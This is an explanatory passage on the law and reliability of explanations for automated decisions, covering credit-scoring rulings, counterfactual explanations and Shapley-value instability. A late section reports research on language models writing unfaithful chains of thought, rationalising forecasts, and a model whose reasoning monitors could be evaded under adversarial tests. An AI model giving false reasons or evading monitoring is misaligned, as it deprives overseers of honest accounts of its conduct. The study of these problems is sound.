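CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22 lets the person give their view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

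The CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual data and their weights as a trade secret. The court rejected the defence that a credit agency only supplies a number and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. If the court had accepted it, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would usually not have known enough to explain it.

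The CJEU had put CK's case on hold until it decided the SCHUFA case. It then asked the Vienna court, which said it still needed an answer because the SCHUFA ruling had not settled what an explanation must contain.

Lenders and agencies can still avoid the rule because, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision probably falls outside the rule if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, and probably falls within it if the officer always follows the score. The phrase "draws strongly" leaves many cases between these two unclear.

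### What the agency had to explain

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" when the agency used her data to reach its result. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The judges reasoned that the right exists to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do before they understand the reasons for it.

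An agency therefore cannot meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A lender that used the 500 trees from the earlier example could not just send the applicant a printout of 1,500 answered questions. It also could not claim that its model was too complicated to explain, because the CJEU held that complexity does not remove the duty. If a lender cannot find a short and true explanation of its model's outputs, the ruling gives it a strong reason not to let that model decide alone.

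The explanation must also be faithful to the calculation "actually applied" in reaching the refusal, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK about a result based on equal weighting, while the operator seems to have acted on a different result. The CJEU held that the agency would have to explain the difference if the Vienna court confirmed that there was one.

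The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it did not make this a general rule. The ruling also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, so a letter that mentioned only the applicant's income, when her debts had counted too, would probably fall short.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access where it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because a state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance. Under this procedure, a judge may read a formula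 that CK never sees, and CK would have to rely on the judge to notice if the agency's account of it was false.

### The smallest change that flips the result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model to give another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe counterfactual explanations as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them.

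To compute one, the lender looks for a changed version of the application that the model would approve and that differs as little as possible from the real one:

make d(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that f(x′) ≥ pass mark

Here x is the real application, x′ the changed one, f the model and d a measure of the distance between the two applications.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

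with both amounts in units of 10,000 euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros a year and owes 10,000 scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, which is two points short. Another 10,000 euros of income would add exactly two points. Debt counts for more, so she could also gain two points by owing 2/3 × 10,000, or about 6,667 euros, less. The lender can therefore tell her that she would have passed with an income of 40,000 instead of 30,000, or with debts of about 3,333 instead of 10,000.

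With this formula, the lender can find the smallest change using only algebra. With 500 trees, software has to change the application and rerun the model again and again. The software never has to look inside the model, so the method suits black boxes. But if an application has ten entries and the software considers five alternatives for each, there are 6¹⁰ possible versions, or about 60 million. Most programs try only some of them and may miss the smallest change.

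The lender can run the model on the changed application to confirm that the change the software found would have led to approval. The applicant also learns what would have got her the loan, which she could not learn from Shapley values.

### Which true answer?

The lender told the applicant about two changes, but there are many others. She would also have passed with 5,000 euros more income and 3,333 less debt, since each of these adds one point. The instruction to find the smallest change does not pick a single winner until somebody decides how to measure it. The table compares three reasonable measures. (For the last one, suppose that incomes typically differ from the middle applicant's by 15,000 euros and debts by 5,000.)

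| Measure of distance | Smallest change that passes |
|---|---|
| Total number of euros | 6,667 less debt |
| Straight-line distance (add the squares, then take the root) | 3,077 more income and 4,615 less debt |
| Total euros, each divided by how much applicants typically differ | 10,000 more income |

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended a measure like the last one, because how large a change of 5,000 euros is depends on how much people differ. That is a sensible choice, but it's still a choice, and it changes the advice from debt to income. Huang and Grote call the problem of having several explanations for one decision the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Because all the explanations are true in this case, a lender can more easily choose the one that suits it best.

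The applicant may also be unable to act on any of them. The formula treats income and debt as if she could change one without affecting the other. Suppose she could earn more only after a training course, and had to borrow 5,000 euros to pay for it. The new debt would lower her score by 1.5 points, so she would then need 17,500 euros of extra income instead of 10,000. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues, who want lenders to look for the easiest action and trace its effects on everything else, rather than the nearest set of numbers that would qualify. This requires a causal model of people's finances, which a lender that only predicts repayment may not have. If she needs three years to pay off the debt, the lender may also have changed its formula by then.

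A counterfactual explanation also doesn't justify the formula. The applicant loses three points for every 10,000 euros of debt. If she lost only one, her score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and she would get the loan. The lender's letter would not prompt her to ask why the weight on debt is three or why the pass mark is 5. To justify the weight, the lender would need evidence about how often people with such debts fail to repay, and to justify the pass mark it would also need to say how many good borrowers it is willing to turn away.

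### Using an explanation to challenge a refusal

The applicant may think the lender got it wrong and want to challenge the refusal rather than earn more and try again. Huang and Grote use "recourse" for help with changing a future decision and "contestability" for information that a person can use to demand that a past one be withdrawn or reviewed. Someone seeking recourse accepts the lender's rule and wants to satisfy it, whereas someone contesting a decision suspects a mistake, which the lender may prefer that she doesn't find. In their account, information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough to warrant a review, even if it doesn't prove her case.

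Counterfactual explanations best support a challenge to a decision when the complaint is discrimination. A second lender might use the same formula but deduct two points from anyone who lives in certain districts. An applicant from one of them who earns 40,000 euros and owes 10,000 would score 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. The lender could truthfully tell her that another 10,000 euros of income would have been enough. It could also truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she lived outside those districts, and only this second statement helps her argue that the lender penalised her for her neighbourhood, which may be a stand-in for race.

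One explanation will rarely both help an applicant pass next time and show whether she was discriminated against. To pass, she needs to hear about things she can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns characteristics like race, sex or age. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual in which an improper characteristic made the difference, even if the software would not have chosen it as the smallest change or the lender does not consider that characteristic the main reason.

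Someone has to look for that counterfactual first, which requires testing characteristics in combination as well as separately. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With n characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

Even the right counterfactual may be only part of the case a person needs to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, whom employers turned down after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that he did badly because of his bipolar disorder, and that the disorder had little effect on his ability to do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same result and explanation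 might not have.

A person can also argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun. The explanation he gets is that his risk would be lower if he were not vegan. This reasoning makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation therefore gives him a good argument against the prediction, if he or someone helping him knows enough medicine to see it.

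Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. Suppose our first applicant really owes only 3,000 euros and a clerk typed 10,000. She will notice that something is wrong if the lender tells her that she would have passed with debts of 3,333 euros or less, but not if it tells her about the extra 10,000 euros of income. Huang and Grote give a similar example of a mortgage applicant and recommend the simpler remedy of showing people the data on file and asking whether it is correct. People in the EU can already demand this because, as the CJEU pointed out in CK's case, a separate part of Article 15 gives them access to their data so that they can check it.

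Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The applicant from the penalised district could ask what would have happened at another address, and the lender could no longer choose which true answer she gets. The limit is necessary because answers reveal how the model works. Anyone who learned the scores of three well-chosen imaginary applicants could work out both weights in our lender's formula and confirm that it adds nothing else. Many people also wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's proposal of expert helpers. They admit that counterfactual explanations would then require far more resources than they first appear to, and leave open how much is acceptable.

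### Main reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give a written statement of reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, as the law firm WBK explains in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Lenders cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. Lenders often choose from standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" or "excessive obligations in relation to income".

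The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose people who just pass earn 35,000 euros and owe 5,000 on average, while applicants as a whole earn 40,000 and owe 10,000. If someone who earns 37,000 and owes 8,000 is refused, the first comparison gives debt as the reason and the second gives income.

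| | Our applicant's points | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Debt | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 1 point behind on income and 1.5 points behind on debt, so debt is the main reason for her refusal. Compared with all applicants, she is 2 points behind on income and level on debt, so the main reason is income. The lender may use either method. She also learns less from a phrase about her debts than from a counterfactual, which would show how much less she would have to owe.

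In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to black boxes. It took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. When the circular was issued, JD Supra's legal commentary *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* criticized it for containing nothing new about those duties and giving lenders no help in meeting them. Applicants lost a published statement of how the regulator reads the law, though a court could still read it the same way.

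### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, people can demand an explanation of a decision made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, if a caseworker stops a benefit after reading a risk score from such a system, her agency would have to explain what part she and the score each played in the decision.

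The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses how Article 86 fits with the GDPR right in CK's case. If a lender's model made the decision without human involvement, the applicant would probably have to rely on the GDPR right.

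It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 from August 2026 or only from December 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept its general starting date of 2 August 2026, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were. For credit and benefit systems, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) relies on this high-risk timetable to treat the later date as the one that matters in practice. A claimant could try to argue that Article 86 already applies because the list of systems already exists, but a lender would reply that nothing on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027.

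If a system was already in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A private lender that keeps its current model unchanged might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Borrowers may get an explanation sooner from the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, consumers will be able to ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. The 2026 paper *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the directive's wording is so close to the GDPR's that lawyers should use the GDPR to work out what such an explanation must contain. If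 so, CK's case would be a guide to ordinary consumer loans too. The GDPR may also change. Proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### French agencies must control their algorithms

France has stricter rules for public agencies. A 2018 law allowed them to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, and senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. The Council upheld the law that June but attached conditions. An agency must keep control of its algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council therefore held that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm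 that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This condition still allows some black boxes. The 500 trees stay the same after training, so they do not revise their own rules. A benefits agency would break the condition if it let the model retrain itself every month on new claims and decide cases before an official had approved the new version. The duty to explain in detail may be harder for a black box to meet, because an official could approve a new version from its test results and still have no intelligible account to give a claimant.

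The Council also dealt with secrecy differently from the CJEU. If an agency cannot disclose the main features of its algorithm without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the only basis for a decision.

When a French agency has used an algorithm to decide about someone, administrative law requires it to tell that person, on request, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where the data came from, the parameters and any weights applied to their case, and the operations it carried out. The table gives short illustrations of what our applicant might be told under each set of rules if the same formula decided about her. A court could demand more.

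| Rules | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| GDPR, after CK's case | We used your income and your debts. You would have passed with 10,000 more income or about 6,667 less debt. |
| US credit law | Excessive obligations in relation to income. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A model scored your application below our pass mark. A loan officer checked the score and refused the loan because of your debts. |
| French public agencies | The score alone decided. We took your income and debts from your application and counted income twice and debt three times. You scored 3 and needed 5. |

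Only the French answer would let her argue about the weights. She could use it because the formula is so short. For the 500 trees, listing the parameters and operations would produce the same printout that nobody can use.

### The Houston teachers

Even a full, clear explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot check whether it is true. This was the main problem for a group of teachers in Houston, Texas, whose school district rated them with EVAAS, a system that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test scores. The district wanted to remove teachers with poor ratings. The company that made EVAAS treated the software as a trade secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the scores.

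The teachers and their union sued. The US Constitution forbids the state from taking people's liberty or property without due process, and a job under contract counted as property for many of these teachers. In 1970 the Supreme Court had applied the same guarantee to welfare, holding that officials must give recipients the reasons and a hearing before stopping their payments.

In May 2017 a federal judge refused the district's request to dismiss the due process claim before trial. He found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, so they could lose their jobs because of a mistake. The system calculated all the scores together, so to correct one score, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which could have changed everyone else's scores.

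The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the claim that the system was too inaccurate to serve the district's aims. There the district needed only a rational connection between the scores and its goal of better teaching, and even a rough measure can have one. The teachers therefore had more success arguing that nobody could check the scores.

The ruling did not force the company to reveal its software. The judge wrote that if a public agency makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm and this denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. In October 2017, the district settled the case before trial and agreed to stop dismissing teachers based on these scores for as long as nobody could verify them.

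## How far can an explanation of a black box be trusted?

The Houston teachers could not check their scores because a company kept its software secret. But even if an agency hides nothing and explains every result with a standard method, the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes what the model did. Or the explanation may be faithful, but many other models could have made the same forecasts and had different explanations.

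### Two predictors that always move together

In an invented example, two of the labour ministry's predictors, the rise in benefit claims (a) and the fall in vacancies (b), have been equal in every month on record. Both are measured so that an average month is 0. One statistician forecasts the rise in unemployment with the rule 2a, another with 2b, and a third with a + b. When both predictors are 3, each rule gives 6. The rules have made identical forecasts every month, so their errors are identical and no test on these records can favour one of them. Yet the Shapley values, which divide a forecast among its predictors, are different for each rule.

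| Rule | Forecast when a = b = 3 | Credit to a | Credit to b | Forecast when a = 3 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2b | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| a + b | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5a − 3b | 6 | 15 | −9 | 12 |

The last rule fits the records as well as the others do, although it treats falling vacancies as a reason to expect less unemployment.

Each row explains its own rule correctly, but the explanations imply incompatible accounts of the labour market. All four rules are equally accurate, so accuracy can't show which account is right. The choice matters when the usual relationship between claims and vacancies changes. For example, if the ministry pays firms to keep advertising jobs, vacancies may fall less while claims keep rising, and the four forecasts then range from 2 to 12. To choose between the rules, the ministry would need data from a time or place where that relationship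 was different.

Many economic series rise and fall together. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, warn that if inflation and interest rates are correlated, the Shapley value for interest rates can include part of inflation's effect. They describe a causal version of Shapley values that avoids this, but it requires the analyst to supply a diagram of what causes what, and a committee that already had a reliable diagram would know much of what it wanted to learn from the explanation.

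An easier remedy is to give related predictors a single joint credit. Claims and vacancies together contribute 6 under all four rules, so the ministry can safely report that figure, but it can't tell the minister which of the two to worry about.

### Training the same model again

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, discusses a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Suppose the lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. According to the preprint, income can be the most important predictor by Shapley value in about half the versions, and the debt ratio in the rest.

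Their central proof starts from two equally good versions of a model, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A ranking of the predictors that is faithful to both versions has to change from one to the other, so it is unstable. A ranking that never changes must either be wrong about one version or leave the two predictors tied.

The type of model affects how unevenly credit is divided between correlated predictors. In gradient boosting, if the first tree happens to use income, it captures most of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, so the debt ratio adds little in later trees. In an idealised version of this process, the predictor used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, it gets about 2.8 times as much, even though the two are equally useful. The formula needs a correction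 to match real models. Credit is more even in a random forest because its trees do not build on one another.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings measure a predictor's importance across many cases, so they apply only indirectly to a single refusal. A refusal letter that cites income may be true of the model that scored the applicant, but if the lender had used different random numbers, it might have sent her an equally true letter about her debts. Neither letter is a reliable guide to what makes people repay.

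As a remedy, they propose averaging the Shapley values of at least 25 trained versions and reporting a tie where the average does not clearly rank one factor above another. This gives a steadier account of the data. But if the lender used only one of those versions to refuse the applicant, the average does not describe the calculation that affected her. EU law, as the court read it in CK's case, requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. To send the averaged explanation, a lender would probably have to average the 25 scores too and base its decision on the result.

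### A test on 25 datasets

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested how much explanations change when the training data change slightly. They used 25 public datasets, on subjects ranging from house prices and crime to gene activity. For the datasets with an outcome to predict, they compared 14 methods of ranking predictors, including Shapley values and the coefficients of simple formulas. They split each dataset at random into training and test data, trained the models, ranked the predictors, and repeated this 100 times.

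One of their measures, average overlap, compares the top predictors in two rankings. Suppose one training run ranks income first, debt second and age third, and the next run swaps income and debt. The first-place predictors differ, so the overlap there is 0. The top two predictors are the same in both runs, as are the top three, so the overlap is 1 in each case. The average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Identical rankings would score 1.

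Many methods scored low. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance with a random forest gave an overlap above 0.9, but every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset. Simple models did not reliably do better than complex ones, and the rankings were notably less stable than the predictions.

Gan and colleagues also checked whether more accurate models have more stable explanations. They found no relationship within most datasets and a statistically significant one in only two. In one of those two, neural networks had predicted badly and given unstable explanations, which was enough to create the relationship. When they looked at each method across datasets, no relationship remained after they corrected for the number of tests. So a ministry cannot assume that a model with an excellent forecasting record has stable explanations.

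Some of the instability comes from the models, since new training data produce a somewhat different model to explain. Some datasets were also extreme. The one on riboflavin production has 71 cases and 4,088 predictors, so chance has a large effect on the results. A central bank with ten carefully chosen predictors may get more stable explanations, but it would have to repeat the test on its own data to find out. Even a stable explanation could be wrong, since a method that ranked predictors alphabetically would give the same ranking every time.

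### Several explanations of one prediction

Different explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction by the same model, which retraining cannot explain. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a refused loan for which one method showed that a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely and another showed that it had made refusal less likely.

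The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom the COMPAS algorithm had scored. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the predictors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty predictors. But on images, the rankings from Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, had a correlation of 0.90.

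Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Suppose the labour ministry's trees raise their forecast sharply when claims pass 12%, and claims are now 30%. A method that measures the effect of a tiny change will give claims no importance, since going from 30% to 30.1% doesn't change the forecast. Shapley values compare this month with others, so they will give claims a lot of importance. A minister who hears only that claims were "important" or "unimportant" doesn't know which of these the analyst measured.

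Data scientists have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. Research has also shown that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

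*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could leave a bank with fewer conflicting explanations of the same decision. But agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that either is right if the model was trained to produce it.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Buckmann and Joseph prefer Shapley values partly because these values add up to the difference between a forecast and the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with this property can be useless for working out what the model would do if one predictor changed, which is a common reason for using them.

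For example, two lenders might score applicants on income alone. Both give someone earning 30,000 euros a score of 60, and both give an average score of 50, so the Shapley value of her income is 10 in both cases. Earning slightly more would raise her score with the first lender but lower it with the second, whose model has a dip just above 30,000 euros. She cannot tell from the Shapley value which lender she is dealing with.

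The theorem covers methods that are both "complete", meaning that the credits add up in the way just described, and "linear". A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each predictor, each predictor gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so do integrated gradients, which add up a model's sensitivity to each predictor along the way from a baseline case to the case being explained.

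Bilodeau and colleagues make two further assumptions:

- The predictor can take any value in a range around the case in question, and some of the baseline data lie outside the part of that range that the user is asking about.
- The family of models is flexible enough to behave in any specified way near the case and follow freely chosen straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

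Now suppose someone uses only the credits to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income here" and "the score falls with income here". Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity the chance of ruling it out when there isn't, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so using the credits is not guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof works like the example of the two lenders. Changing the model far from the applicant changes the baseline, so a model with any given behaviour near her can be built to produce any credit.

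This worst-case result does not apply to straight-line formulas, whose effects Shapley values recover exactly. It also does not strictly cover the ministry's 500 trees, whose forecasts change in steps, but two sets of trees could reproduce the lenders' scores. A defender of Shapley values could reply that real models rarely resemble the worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and moved individual predictors up and down by as much as a tenth of their range to see how the outputs changed. In almost all the experiments, Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction raised the output and whether the predictor mattered. Methods based only on small changes sometimes did much better on the tables, but they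 were no better than guessing on the images.

The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, the question is whether a small change in ten predictors together can move the output by more than 1%. Provided the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms. For a single predictor, their formula requires only five runs. A lender can also check counterfactual explanations by running its model.

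### When a language model writes out its reasons

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks it for the probability of a recession, it will produce a number and several paragraphs of reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may have little to do with what led to the number, even when it is plausible and looks like the explanation that other black boxes lack.

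Researchers can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and asking again. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut and lists rising unemployment as the decisive factor. Researchers then give it the same material, except that unemployment is now falling. If the answer is still 70%, unemployment was not decisive. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this type, in which the altered question is built from the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning. It also suggests using the results to train models to reason more faithfully.

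A second test checks for influences that the reasoning leaves out. The researchers might add a false rumour that the central bank's governor is about to resign. If the forecast jumps to 85% and the reasoning never mentions the rumour, the reasoning has not told the reader why the forecast changed. Researchers have also made a model forget one of its written steps to see whether its answer changes, according to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models trained to reason at length. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to judge whether another model's reasoning is faithful. This is convenient, but a judge that sees only the written reasoning may miss a well-written false account.

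Unfaithful reasoning is hard to spot in forecasts. A reader can check the steps of a mathematical proof, but there is no single correct route to a 70% chance of a rate cut. Researchers often want to test a language model on past events that it has already read about, so they tell it to reason as if it did not know the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared this pretended ignorance with real ignorance. The models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest accounts of their reasoning but showed the largest gaps between the two conditions. The paper suggests that their training teaches them to rationalise predictions instead of deriving them openly. For a finance ministry, tidy reasoning is therefore no evidence that the model reached its forecast that way.

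Newer models may also be harder to check through their written reasoning. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to the technology news site The Stack. Monitorability is how well people or other programs can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI said its findings indicated that models like Astra could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions, but that the findings came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to do so. It also said it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. In OpenAI's overall tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

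These tests looked for misbehaviour, so they do not measure how often Astra gives false reasons for an economic forecast. Still, an agency that plans to justify its forecasts by publishing a model's reasoning cannot assume that the next model's reasoning will be as informative. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

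### Shapley values for a language model's inflation answers

An analyst can also ignore the written reasons and measure which parts of the question affected the answer. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) did this at the Bank of England in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. They had it answer as each respondent to the Bank's February 2023 household survey. Each question described the person's age, income, home and so on, listed recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else, and asked how much prices had risen over the past year. The model had to choose an answer without explaining it.

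Shapley values are usually hard to calculate for text because a paragraph has no natural list of predictors. Here, the price figures were separate pieces that the researchers could include or omit. They treated food and restaurants as one piece, which left three pieces and eight combinations. The model's average answer was 11.8%, while official inflation was 9.2%. The last column multiplies each price rise by the item's share of household spending, which gives its rough contribution to actual inflation.

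| Prices in the question | Share of spending | Shapley value (points) | Price rise × share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% | 6.18 | 2.4 |
| Energy | 4% | 2.79 | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 79% | 1.76 | 3.9 |

(The paper gives the sum of the three Shapley values as 11.73, but they add up to 10.73, so one of them may be a misprint.)

The model gave food far too much weight, a mistake that human respondents make too. When Anesti and colleagues varied the food and restaurant figures over a range, the model's answer rose about four times as fast as their share of spending justified. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running a model repeatedly in this way, and doing so revealed patterns that a single set of Shapley values could not. The answer hardly changed as the figure for "everything else" rose from 0% to 2%, then began to rise. When food inflation was very high, the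 answer no longer rose steadily with it. Anesti and colleagues concluded that the model lacked a consistent representation of how consumer price inflation works.

The size of a contribution also depends on how the analyst calculates it. Switching on the energy figure alone added 1.74 points, but its Shapley value was 2.79, because high energy prices had a bigger effect when food prices were also high. An analyst would have to tell the committee which of these numbers it was looking at. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the fourfold reaction to food prices may not apply to them, but the method would work on any model that answers such questions.

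### Looking inside the model

While a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and train a small additional model, called a probe, to estimate things from them, such as how likely the answer is to be correct. A probe may pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's written answer. Anesti and colleagues cite several studies which found that language models contain more knowledge than their written answers show.

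*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes real evidence from a forecasting question, or inserts misleading evidence, and measures how much this changes both the model's stated probability and the estimate a probe reads from inside the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting a report of factory closures barely changes the stated chance of a recession, from 70% to 69%, but lowers the probe's estimate from 0.8 to 0.5. The deletion had an effect inside the model that its answer hardly showed, and an analyst with only the text would have had no reason to look further. The study also uses the probe's reading directly, as a kind of lie detector, when the written reasoning does not mention the altered evidence.

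But this is far from a full explanation of the forecast. The probe in the example shows that the deleted report affected the model's internal activity, but not how the model combined it with share prices, interest rates and everything else in the question. It can detect only what somebody trained it to detect. A probe can also find information that did not influence the answer. For example, it might find clear signs of the oil price in the model's internal activity even though the forecast would have been the same without them. To rule that out, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see whether the forecast changes.

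Recording every number instead would only recreate the problem of the 500 trees on a much larger scale. Many institutions could not record the numbers at all, because companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its inner workings private. Probes are also predictive models, so someone has to measure their errors too.

### Good enough for finding mistakes

People who use these methods every day can reply that an imperfect explanation is better than none. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging and other tests, and they work well in that role. If a Shapley value shows that vacancies added 3 points to this month's forecast when they normally add 0.3, an analyst will check the vacancy figure and may find an extra zero. It hardly matters whether the 3 was exact, because the analyst uses it only to decide where to look.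 Correcting the figure and running the model again will confirm the mistake.

Such a search can find errors but can't show that there are none. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a predictor can have zero credit even when the model is sensitive to it. They cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the estimated benefit of the treatment. A lender would make the same mistake if it found a Shapley value of zero for an applicant's district and told a court that its model ignored where people live. To check, the lender should change the district for many applicants and rerun the model.

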